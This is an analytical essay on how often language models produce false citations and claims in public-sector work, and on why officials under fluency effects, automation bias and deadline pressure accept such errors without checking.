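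A "deep research" agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro had the worst rate, 13.3%. Such agents run many searches and write a long report. This one gave 113 links per report, so about 15 of them were probably invented. OpenAI's deep research agent gave 41 links per report and had a rate of 3.5%, or one or two invented links per report.

The study checked whether links exist, not whether the pages support the claims, so it can't detect unsupported citations.

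### Summarising documents

False summaries are harder to count than fabricated references, because they can't be checked against a database. Someone has to compare each summary with the whole original and decide whether each omission matters.

Researchers often avoid that work by comparing the model's summary with a person's. The older measures count shared words and match human judgments of quality poorly. They are especially weak for official documents, where one word can change the meaning. The summary "the minister approved the scheme" shares nearly all its words with "the minister has not approved the scheme".

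*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) compared 39 models for German public administration on summarisation, question answering and topic extraction. The researchers, who work for Bundesdruckerei in Berlin, used ten German-language datasets. They built some of these from administrative material and kept them private so that developers could not train on them. *MÖVE* combined several measures, including word overlap, similarity of meaning, and scores from a language model acting as judge.

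No model came first at everything in the MÖVE benchmark, and size was a poor predictor of quality. MÖVE scores hallucination separately from summarisation, and a procurement officer needs to look at both scores, since a summary can closely resemble a good one and still contain an invented figure. The benchmark compares models with one another, so a caseworker can't tell from its rankings what share of summaries will misstate a file.

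Artificial Analysis applies a stricter standard to document work in its version of a legal test from the company Harvey, which has 120 tasks across 24 areas of practice. Graders compare each piece of work with the source documents and give no credit if it contains a material hallucination, however good the rest is. This is closer to the right standard for officials, because a largely accurate summary of an asylum interview can still lead to the wrong decision.

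Trials inside government can measure errors in two ways that often get mixed up. An evaluator can compare a sample of summaries with the originals, or ask staff whether they noticed any mistakes. Suppose 10% of summaries contain a serious error and staff catch a third of those. The comparison will give an error rate of 10%, and the survey about 3%. The survey figure also falls when staff check less, so a tool can appear to improve without changing. A caseworker who reads the summary instead of the file has almost no way to notice an omission.

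### Answering questions about public services

The largest test of this task comes from the Open Data Institute in London. For *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write 22,066 questions and expected answers from the text of gov.uk, the UK government's website. Three people checked a sample of 100. The questions cover topics such as benefits, tax and immigration, and each comes from an imagined person with a specific age, income and region. The researchers then put 7,355 of the questions to seven models, and a sample of 500 to four OpenAI models. The models received a basic instruction and no gov.uk pages.

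To score an answer, a small language model split it into separate claims, and compared each claim with the facts in the expected answer. Precision is the share of the model's claims that the expected answer supports. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of expected facts, up to a maximum of 1. The final score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

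If the expected answer has four facts and the model makes eight claims, six of them supported, then precision is 0.75, recall is 1, and the score is about 0.86. Average scores ranged from 0.75 for Kimi-K2-Instruct to 0.87 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

A score of 0.87 does not mean that 13% of the claims were false, since the two unsupported claims in the example might be true but missing from the expected answer. But the grading may have been generous. Haiku made on average 17 more claims than the expected answer contained, yet it could only average 0.87 if the grader accepted at least 77% of its claims. It is odd that short reference answers could support so many.

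ChatGPT 5.2 had a median score of 0.96 but a mean of 0.81, so most of its answers were close to perfect and a minority were very poor. The models almost never declined to answer. The highest refusal rate was 1.4%, and most of the others were low enough that they could be errors by the software that detected refusals. A member of the public, or an official answering one, would get bad answers in much the same form as good ones.

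The obvious remedy is to give the model good sources, and an Icelandic trial tested two ways of doing that. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a government-funded service that answers questions about the European Union, before it reopened for Iceland's August 2026 referendum. Google's Gemini models answered 287 questions twice, once from about 670 expert-written articles and once by searching the open web. Five experts reviewed 449 of the answers.

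The experts reviewed 187 web-search answers and flagged at least one cited source in 65 of them (35%), almost always as untrustworthy or irrelevant. They flagged the curated articles, which dated from 2011 to 2013, much less often and only for being out of date. The model declined to answer when those articles did not cover a question, and it answered more questions with web search.

The 35% measures bad sources, not false statements, since an answer can be right while citing a partisan blog. Still, an official who has to defend a letter needs a reliable source. Telling the model which websites to prefer raised the share of citations to those sites only from 12% to 21%.

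### Why one headline rate misleads

OpenAI's own error rates for GPT-5 differ widely. At the launch in August 2025, Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025) reported that 9.6% of GPT-5's claims were incorrect, against 12.9% for GPT-4o. The later GPT-5.2 system card gave a rate of 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking. The two GPT-5 figures come from different versions and different tests, but someone looking for "the GPT-5 hallucination rate" could find either.

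Relative figures are less useful to officials, who need the actual error rate to decide how much to check. According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, OpenAI says that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. The rate could have fallen from 20% to under 10%, or from 2% to under 1%.

Even the ranking of models can depend on how they are tested. In their main test of links, Rao and colleagues found that 9.4% of the links from Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not open, compared with 8.5% from GPT-5.1 and 4.2% from Gemini 2.5 Pro. They then repeated the test on a fifth of the same questions with a different link checker. The failure rates were now 16.0% for GPT-5.1, 6.1% for Gemini and 4.9% for Claude, so Claude went from worst to best. When the models could use that checker on their own answers, all three rates were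 below 1%. A procurement team that asks only which model is most accurate would miss the much larger effect of giving the model a link checker.

Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026), in *From Values to Benchmarks*, tested more than 30 models in Dutch for the City of Amsterdam and found that a model that answers well does not necessarily admit what it doesn't know. The city's advisory board had asked for models to be tested on whether they admit this. Its members said they could accept a model that failed to answer, as long as it was honest about its limits.

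None of these tests reproduces an official's working day. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, reviewed 1,304 papers on tests for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps. They looked for tests that use realistic public-sector tasks, cover a whole process, and report cost and fairness as well as accuracy. No test met all their criteria. The rates above are therefore good evidence that models produce false material on this kind of work, but they don't reliably show how much a particular office will get.

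### From one claim to a whole document

Suppose a model gets each claim wrong 2% of the time and a report contains 60 claims. The expected number of false claims is 60 × 0.02 = 1.2. The chance that all 60 are right is 0.98^60, or about 0.30. So the report has about a 70% chance of containing at least one false claim, and about a 34% chance of containing two or more.

| Error rate per claim | 20 claims | 60 claims | 200 claims |
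|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 15% | 38% | 80% |
| 2% | 33% | 70% | 98% |
| 5% | 64% | 95% | over 99.9% |

The percentages in the table are the chance of at least one false claim. The calculation assumes that every claim is equally likely to be false and that errors are independent, meaning that one false claim does not affect the chance that the next is false.

Real errors probably cluster. If a model misreads a table, every figure it takes from that table may be wrong, and if it invents a study, it can also invent the sample size and finding. Suppose the 60 claims come in 12 groups of five, and each group is either entirely right or entirely wrong. At the same 2% error rate, the chance that a report contains at least one error falls to about 22%. The expected number of false claims is still 1.2, because clustering does not change the average. Fewer reports would contain errors, but those that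 did would contain at least five.

OpenAI reported that 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were wrong and that 5.8% of its responses had at least one major error. If errors were independent, these rates would imply about seven claims per response. If responses contained more claims than that, either the errors clustered in fewer responses or many were too minor to count as major.

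## Why fluent answers are accepted without checking

Somebody usually reads a report before it goes out and could catch its false claims. The second premise of the argument is that this reader tends to accept fluent text whether or not it is true. One possible reason is that the text itself is persuasive, even to someone who doesn't know a machine wrote it. The reader could also be inclined to defer to machines.

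Fluency, or ease of reading, is the best-studied property of the text. Chatbot answers also tend to sound confident, be fairly long and have correct formatting, including italics in case names.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgment. Complacency means monitoring a system less closely than its error rate warrants, typically because it has worked so far. Trust is the expectation that the system will be right, and an official can trust a chatbot and still check its answers. None of the three depends on prose, since people can also defer to a number or a warning light.

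The result may be overreliance, which means accepting a system's answer when it is wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) uses a wider definition, which includes handing over decisions that a model is not fit to make. It adds that overreliance is harder to measure with language models because an answer can be partly correct. For example, an official who checks a draft and deletes one invented case but leaves another in has still overrelied on it.

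Experimenters can tell the causes apart by changing one thing at a time. If everyone gets the same advice but only half are told it came from a computer, any difference in how they respond comes from their attitude to computers. If only the wording of the answer changes, any difference comes from the text.

### Easy reading and judged truth

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Some were in red or blue, which were easy to read, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. Colour had no bearing on whether a statement was true, but the students judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy-to-read ones significantly more often.

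The effect was small, with a standardised size (d) of about 0.13. If both sets of ratings follow bell curves, a random rating from the higher set would exceed a random one from the lower set about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Repetition has a larger effect. In 2010, Dechêne and colleagues pooled 70 studies and found that people rated statements as truer if they had encountered them before, with a d of 0.49, or about 64% on the same comparison.

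Other ways of making a statement easier to process have similar effects. In *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Unkelbach (2010) describe an experiment in which people found sayings more believable when they rhymed. For example, they found "Birds of a feather flock together" more believable than a version ending in "flock conjointly". In another experiment, participants were told that all the statements from one speaker were false. They later judged those statements true more often than new ones, apparently because they remembered the content and forgot the warning. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists legible handwriting, clear sound and a familiar accent among the factors that make information easier to process.

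People notice when text is easy to read, but they are bad at telling why. Reber and Unkelbach think people may therefore mistake a statement that resembles earlier ones for one they have read before. If so, this would make false output from language models easier to believe, because the models produce likely continuations of text, and an invented court holding resembles hundreds of real ones. But Reber and Unkelbach found little research on whether resemblance alone makes a statement seem true, and findings about trivia printed in red letters may not apply to policy briefs.

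The effect also depends on contrast, and was especially strong when an easy statement surprised readers after a run of moderately difficult ones. A document that is easy to read throughout offers no such contrast, so fluency may add less to its credibility than the trivia experiments suggest. An official who turns from the text of a regulation to a chatbot's summary does encounter that contrast.

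People can also learn to distrust easy reading. Unkelbach gave participants a training session in which every easily read statement was false and every difficult one was true. Afterwards, they believed difficult new statements more than easy ones. But the participants knew which training statements were false. Officials rarely get such feedback on chatbot text, because undetected errors can't be reported to them.

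### Why good prose used to be evidence

Reber and Unkelbach use Bayes' theorem to show that how easily a statement is processed is a reliable sign of its truth as long as most of the statements a person has met are true. Suppose someone has heard 1,000 claims, 800 of them true, and has forgotten where each came from. A claim that feels familiar because it is one of the 1,000 then has an 80% chance of being true. If only 300 had been true, familiarity would be a reason for doubt. In later experiments, consistent with this account, participants judged statements they knew to be true easier to read than statements they knew to be false.

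Good prose used to be informative for a further reason, which has to do with the writer. Suppose half the memos that reach a manager come from careful officials and half from careless ones. Careful officials produce a clean, well-organised memo 90% of the time, and careless ones 30% of the time. The chance that a clean memo comes from a careful official is then

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

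so the manager does well to be reassured by clean prose. Now give everyone a chatbot, and let both groups produce clean memos 95% of the time. The same calculation gives 0.50, which is what the manager would have guessed without reading a word. The figures are invented, but the result doesn't depend on them. Once careful and careless writers produce clean memos equally often, cleanness says nothing about which of them wrote the memo.

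Language models have made polished, detailed text a weaker sign of accuracy, most of all in citations. A person who types a case name, volume, page and year has usually looked at the case, because inventing convincing details is harder than copying them. A language model can invent them just as easily, so its false citations are formatted as neatly as real ones.

People who don't know a subject well tend to show it in their writing, such as with a vague sentence or a note to look something up later. But AI "carries few markers of doubt", says Steven Shaw, a Wharton School researcher who studies how people use AI, in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026).

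If a chatbot is right 98% of the time, a fluent sentence from it is probably true. But the false 2% read just as well, so fluency can't help a reader find them. A reader who knows the field has other clues, as Fivehouse did with Renfer's brief.

### Experiments with chatbot answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues kept the answers the same and changed the wording. They recruited 301 people in the United States online. For each of 40 questions, participants saw a language model's answer and explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now old. The researchers chose questions that the models often got wrong, so only 50% to 63% of the answers were right.

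Of the participants, 122 saw the models' original explanations. The other 179 saw versions the models generated under instructions about tone and length. In these versions, the answer was worded as "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure" and came with a long explanation, a short one or none. The median long explanation had 64 to 115 words and the median short one 24 to 34, depending on the model.

People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. But longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this with AUC, the probability that a person had more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical test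 favoured no real difference. Long explanations apparently raised confidence about as much for wrong answers as for right ones.

The wording of doubt also had a strong effect. For all three models, "somewhat sure" lowered people's confidence compared with "sure", and "not sure" lowered it further. Readers therefore react sensibly to hedges, but the models' ordinary explanations did not hedge where they should have, so much of the available information about which answers were doubtful never reached the reader. The models' internal probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78, compared with about 0.6 for people who read the ordinary explanations.

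A hedge has less effect on readers who have no other basis for judging an answer. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024), participants saw a model's confidence as a percentage. One wrote that anything under 50% "made me very skeptical", but another relied on the AI "regardless" when they had no confidence in their own answer.

These experiments measure whether people believe an answer better than whether they would check it. Steyvers and colleagues told the people who judged trivia answers not to look anything up. An official can look things up, and the experiment can't be used to estimate how many would.

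In a study published in 2025, Spatharioti and colleagues tested a task closer to ordinary work. Some participants compared products using a search tool built on a language model, and others used a conventional search engine. Those using the language model finished faster and with fewer queries. They chose about as accurately as the search engine group when the model's information was right, but they tended to follow it even when it was wrong.

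People don't necessarily do better when they can question the chatbot. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a small study in which ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and the participant's final answer agreed with it in 9 of them. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 40% to 90%. Follow-up questions did not make participants more accurate. Participants switched from a wrong answer to a right one three times, and in two of those cases ChatGPT had changed its answer first. Asking the chatbot again does not verify its first answer, because both answers come from the same source.

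People can be confident and wrong even when their only task is to check claims. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), participants given a model's explanations or retrieved passages reported an average confidence above 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, in their wrong judgments. Retrieved passages made them more confident than explanations did, whether they were right or wrong. A page of sources may reassure officials in the same way, whatever it contains. The time participants spent on a claim barely correlated with their accuracy (0.099), so the time someone spends on a document is poor evidence that they have verified it.

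Differences between readers also matter. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people who trusted chatbots more gave more right answers when the chatbot was right, and fewer when it was wrong. People who were more familiar with chatbots also tended to be less accurate when the chatbot was wrong, so an office can't assume that its most experienced users are its safest. Participants who reported more difficulty with the chatbot did better when it was wrong. This is only a correlation, so the difficulty may have made them think harder, or they may have found the task difficult because they had noticed something was wrong.

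### Automation bias and complacency

Research on deference to machines began long before chatbots, and much of it concerns aircraft cockpits, control rooms and medicine. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed it in 2010 and traced both complacency and automation bias to the way people direct their attention. Complacency appears mainly when someone is doing other tasks at the same time. Both experts and beginners show it, and practice alone doesn't remove it.

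Researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. An official makes the first kind of error by copying an invented citation into a letter. The second kind occurs when a summary leaves out an appeal deadline and the official, who hasn't opened the file, misses it.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested whether people defer to machines in particular or to advice in general. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then got advice from either "an AI algorithm" or "a human analyst" and could change their answer. The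 advice was right or wrong at random.

Whether the advice came from the AI or the analyst made little difference. Members of the public changed their answer 12.1% of the time after advice from the AI and 11.1% after advice from the analyst. For cadets the figures were 6.5% and 6.1%, and neither gap was statistically significant. Cadets did respond to a more useful fact, switching nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested as when they heard that it was still in training.

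In the easier rounds, participants could see enough to work out the answer themselves. Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong, the public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of rounds and the cadets in 3.9%. Using a statistical model, Kahn and colleagues estimated that when the advice was wrong, the public followed it 18.2% of the time and the cadets 8.3%. The cadets' advantage remained after an adjustment for skill at the task, and training may explain it. But the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was far more familiar.

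The study's figure for how often participants rejected correct AI advice looks too high. It reports about 45% of rounds for both groups, which would make excessive distrust a bigger problem than excessive trust. But the calculation uses almost exactly as many rounds as there were easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. Participants who kept a correct answer in those rounds would be counted as rejecting correct advice.

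People can also distrust automated systems too much. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Its combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overrode it.

### Whether better models get checked less

If people relax when a system works well, they may check a more accurate model less. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

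Experiments on visual search show a similar pattern. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled baggage scans, and varied how often a tool was present. People missed a larger share of the tools when tools were rarer. Someone who rarely finds anything gives up sooner and becomes more willing to answer that nothing is there.

| Images containing a tool | Tools missed | Missed tools per 1,000 images |
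|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 |

The last column, which multiplies the other two, shows that fewer tools were missed in total. People became much worse at finding them, but the tools became rare even faster. On these figures, a more accurate model would still leave fewer errors in finished documents, although each remaining error would be more likely to go unnoticed.

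A more accurate model leaves readers with more false claims only if they check so much less that it outweighs the drop in errors. Suppose a model gets 5% of claims wrong and readers catch four fifths of the errors, so that 1% of claims are false and uncaught. If a newer model gets 2% wrong, more errors get through only if readers catch less than half of them. If readers stop checking altogether, twice as many get through as with the first model. If a model gets only 0.8% wrong, fewer get through than with the first model even if nobody checks.

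The calculation leaves out how much an office uses a language model and how hard its errors are to spot, both of which could change the result. An office that finds a model reliable will probably use it more, and five times as many documents at half the error rate would contain more errors in total. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot, whereas in the search experiment a rare tool was as visible as a common one. A better model may get rid of the absurd errors first and leave subtle ones, such as a quotation with one word missing.

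The people searching images in the experiment also knew what a tool looked like and that their job was to find one, but an official who reads a draft for tone or length may not be looking for false claims at all.

### Evidence on public servants

In a set of Dutch experiments published in 2023, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc looked for automation bias in public decisions. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert.

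A second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and the supposed source of the prediction again made no significant difference. The researchers call this selective adherence, meaning that people follow advice when it suits what they already think.

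A third experiment, with more than 1,300 civil servants, again found no automation bias. It also found no selective adherence. The experiment took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory effects. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made the civil servants more alert. If they are right, the result may not hold in a country without a recent scandal.

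Together with the aircraft experiment, this is fairly good evidence against the idea that people give advice special weight because a machine produced it. They may still accept wrong advice, though. Both experiments compared an algorithm with a human expert, and people who defer too much to both would produce the same result.

I also doubt that these results carry over fully to prose. A predicted score is a single claim, and the participants could compare it with their own first answer or with other evidence about the teacher. An official who asks a chatbot for a draft often has neither a view of their own yet nor other evidence, and the draft includes its own reasons and references. It may also contain 60 claims, most of them right. Rejecting it means writing another draft, which takes more work than rejecting a score. For these reasons I expect officials to accept wrong prose more readily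 than a wrong score, though this is an argument and not a measurement.

Selective adherence probably applies better to chatbots. A chatbot's draft usually argues the side the user asked for, and people have less reason to question a sentence that helps them. The false passages in Renfer's brief all favored his side, but he may never have read them, so that may not be why they stayed in.

There is still little direct evidence on officials and chatbots. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper on delays in SNAP, the American food assistance programme, mentions a randomised trial in which accurate chatbots helped caseworkers answer factual questions. That matches the results with the general public, but provides little evidence of what caseworkers do with a wrong answer. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, warns that civil servants may develop automation bias if they use AI to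 research and design policy, and calls for more research.

### When relying on the model is reasonable

Nobody checks everything, and a person who relies on a usually correct source will sometimes be wrong without having done anything unreasonable. Wharton Executive Education writes that deferring to AI "may be entirely rational" in well-defined tasks where AI is more accurate than human judgment.

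In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants picked the model's answer to multiple-choice questions 82% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time. Most participants knew little about the subjects, so agreeing with a mediocre model was better than guessing, but they were too confident when they agreed.

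An official usually has a better alternative than guessing, which is to look at the source. Whether that is worth the trouble depends on the stakes. Let *p* be the chance that a claim is false, *q* the chance that a check would reveal it, *L* the cost of letting a false claim through, and *c* the cost of the check. Checking pays when

p × q × L > c

Suppose 2% of claims are false, and checking a claim takes five minutes and catches 90% of the false ones. Checking then saves time on average if a false claim would take more than about 4.6 hours to put right. A wrong date in an internal note probably wouldn't take that long, but a benefit wrongly refused to a family, or a court brief with an invented quotation, would take far longer. If a better model lowers the error rate to 0.2%, the threshold rises to about 46 hours, and skipping many more checks becomes reasonable.

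The calculation helps only if the official knows *p* for the particular claim. A model that is right 98% of the time overall may be right far less often about page numbers, so an official who checks the citations and skims the rest will do better than one who applies the average to every claim. Someone who judges *p* by how well the draft reads will underestimate *p* for the false claims, because they read as well as the true ones.

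The error also often harms someone other than the person who saved the five minutes. A caseworker who skips a check gets home earlier, but an applicant may lose a month's income as a result. Unless someone traces the mistake back to the caseworker, *L* is close to zero for the caseworker, and never checking can be quite rational.

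## What deadline pressure does to checking

An official who won't face consequences for a mistake has little reason to spend five minutes looking for it, and even less when the document is due in an hour. Time pressure means having, or feeling that one has, less time than a task needs.

A deadline might let false material through in three ways. Officials might use a chatbot for work they would otherwise have done themselves, accept its wrong answers more readily, or run out of time to open the sources. All three can happen at once, as in Renfer's account of his lost draft, but they have different remedies. Training or a better-designed tool might help rushed staff who trust a chatbot too much, but staff who have no time to look anything up need more time or less text.

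Experiments support some of these effects better than others. Results on acceptance conflict, and there is little sign that a short time limit makes people use a chatbot more. Lost checking time is the most plausible of the three effects, but experimenters have studied it least.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer without evaluating it. In cognitive offloading, by contrast, a person hands part of a mental task to a tool but still judges the result. An official who asks a chatbot for cases on a legal point is offloading if they then read the cases, but has surrendered if they paste the list into a brief without reading them. Shaw and Nave expected surrender to be more likely under time pressure.

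Participants solved seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind quickly and the right one takes some thought. The best-known puzzle of this type asks what a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think of ten cents, but the answer is five. Some participants had a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, on the same page, and could ask it anything or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one to each puzzle, with a short explanation.

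In Study 1, a laboratory study of 359 people, 238 had the chatbot and 121 did not. The people with the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they consulted it, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They were also more confident, averaging 77 out of 100 against 65 for people without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

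The 79.8% overstates the harm. The chatbot's wrong answer was always the one that people tend to think of by themselves, and people without a chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Many participants who "followed" the wrong answer would have made the same mistake alone. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure, but it averages in the puzzles on which participants never opened the chat. If having a chatbot made no difference on those, the drop on the rest was

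14.3 / 0.528 ≈ 27 percentage points

So for every 100 times that participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they lost about 27 right answers.

Shaw and Nave inferred surrender from the final answer, so the results also don't show directly that anyone stopped thinking. A participant who gave the chatbot's wrong answer was counted as surrendering, even if they had studied the explanation and found it convincing. The experiment is therefore strong evidence of overreliance, but weaker evidence about what participants were thinking.

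### A limit of 30 seconds

In Study 2, 485 people solved the puzzles in a laboratory or online. A randomly chosen 228 had 30 seconds for each puzzle, with a countdown, and the other 257 had no time limit. Everyone had the chatbot for six of the seven puzzles.

| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Consulted the chatbot | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed it when it was right | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed it when it was wrong | 74.6% | 72.3% |
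| Solved the puzzle, chatbot available | 51.9% | 38.9% |
| Solved the puzzle, no chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |

The time limit made people worse at the puzzles with or without the chatbot. It did not make them consult the chatbot more or follow its wrong answers more, but they followed its right answers less often. Shaw and Nave counted a puzzle as wrong if time ran out, so some of that drop may come from people who read the right answer too late to enter it.

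The thirty-second limit gave participants a reason to consult the chatbot, but it left them barely enough time to type a question and read the reply. An official with two days left has the same reason and enough time. The result is therefore weak evidence that deadlines don't increase chatbot use in offices.

Using the chatbot regularly apparently helped participants somewhat when they were short of time, but not when they had plenty. With the 30-second limit, participants who consulted it at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles it got right and 12.1% of those it got wrong. If it was wrong half the time, that averages about 42%, compared with 34.0% for participants who used it once or never. Without a limit, the two groups did about equally well, at 50% and 51.5% respectively. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

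Shaw and Nave also pooled their three experiments and looked only at cases where someone consulted the chatbot and received a wrong answer. Under the 30-second limit, people rejected the wrong answer and solved the puzzle in only 6.2% of cases, about 12 percentage points less than without the limit. They rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong in 13.8% of cases, about 8 points more. The odds of following a wrong answer rather than correcting it were 3.19 times as high under time pressure (p = 0.044). The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.03 to 9.88, so the real increase could be negligible or nearly tenfold.

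Two thirds of the lost corrections became failed corrections, in which participants distrusted the chatbot but didn't find the right answer in time. That looks more like too little time to check than too much trust. Officials are often better placed than these participants, because they can delete a citation they suspect without knowing the correct one.

The pooled shares imply that people under the time limit followed wrong answers 80% of the time, but the Study 2 figure is 72.3%. The two figures should agree. Perhaps the analyses treated timeouts differently.

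### When the advice is already on the screen

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, did find that haste increased overreliance. Their participants played doctors who had to choose a medicine for a sick alien, using its symptoms and a list of rules. An AI recommended a medicine and gave a reason. The researchers set its accuracy at 0.70. It recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a wrong one 20% of the time, and one that worked but wasn't the best 20% of the time, which earned half a point:

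0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.70

The study measured overreliance as the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that people adopted, so the figures include some answers that were suboptimal rather than wrong. People under time pressure saw a timer that allowed 60 seconds per alien. It turned orange, then red, and then counted into negative numbers, but people could keep working. Many office deadlines can also be missed, though doing so is unpleasant.

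In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the timer. Among those who saw the AI's recommendation before answering, overreliance was 51% without the timer and 56% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). However, people who had worked against the timer stayed fast after it disappeared, which made the later untimed blocks a poor comparison.

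In a second experiment, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes, either with the timer or without it. Among those who saw the recommendation first, overreliance was 41% without the timer and 59% with it (p = 0.008). It rose less, from 36% to 44%, among participants who had to give their own answer before seeing the recommendation.

In the first experiment, participants kept working quickly after the time pressure ended, which may matter as much as the main result. If the same happens in offices, staff used to rushing may not go back to checking when their workload eases. But Swaroop and colleagues had not predicted this pattern, and their participants spent only 20 minutes on the task.

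Despite the overreliance, people who saw the recommendation first lost very little accuracy when rushed. Their average score fell from 0.77 to 0.74, while their time per alien fell from 76 seconds to 41. The average score of people with no AI fell from 0.66 to 0.51. A manager looking at these averages would probably conclude that the AI had made the deadline harmless.

At those average speeds, a participant would treat about 16 aliens in 20 minutes without the timer and 29 with it. Four in ten recommendations were wrong or second-best, so the participant would adopt about 2.6 poor recommendations without the timer (16 × 0.4 × 0.41) and about 6.8 with it (29 × 0.4 × 0.59). The timer would raise output by about 80% and the number of poor recommendations adopted by about 160%. An office that uses a chatbot to clear a backlog could face the same problem even if the average quality of its letters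 hardly changed.

Haste increased overreliance on the alien doctors' AI but not on Shaw and Nave's chatbot, possibly because the alien doctors saw the recommendation automatically, while the puzzle solvers had to ask for it. People who choose to ask may already be inclined to accept the answer. The puzzle solvers who asked followed about three quarters of the wrong answers even without a time limit, which left less room for an increase. No experiment has tested this explanation. If it is right, deadlines should do more damage where software shows officials a draft automatically than where they have to open a chatbot themselves.

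### When in the decision the pressure falls

A deadline can also make people rely on advice less. In a study by Cao and colleagues (2023), summarised by Swaroop and colleagues, people always gave their own answer before seeing an AI's recommendation. The researchers shortened either the time for the first answer or the time for reconsidering it. Cutting the time to reconsider usually reduced reliance on the AI, while cutting the time for the first answer did not consistently increase it.

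These results make sense if changing an answer takes time, because a rushed person tends to keep the answer they already have. If they came up with it themselves, they are less likely to adopt the AI's errors, but also less likely to accept its corrections. If it came from the AI, they are more likely to leave its errors in place. Swaroop and colleagues explain their own results similarly, drawing on research on anchoring, the tendency to start from the first piece of information and adjust away from it. People under time pressure may stop adjusting too soon.

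So it may matter a good deal whether an official uses a chatbot at the start of the work or at the end. An official who has written a brief and asks a chatbot for comments an hour before the deadline will probably ignore most of them, while one who started from a chatbot's draft will probably leave most of it unchanged.

All of these participants were members of the public. The best evidence on specialists comes from Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*. They asked 28 pathology experts, most with at least ten years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts did this once alone and again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. For half of the images they had a ten-second timer, and the image blurred after 7.5 seconds.

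The researchers measured reliance on the AI with an index:

reliance = |final − own| / (|final − AI| + |final − own|)

The index is 0 if the expert keeps their own earlier estimate and 1 if they adopt the AI's. It averaged 0.49 without the timer and 0.55 with it (one-tailed p = 0.005). If an expert first estimated 40% and the AI estimated 60%, an index of 0.49 would mean a final estimate of 49.8%, and 0.55 would mean 51%.

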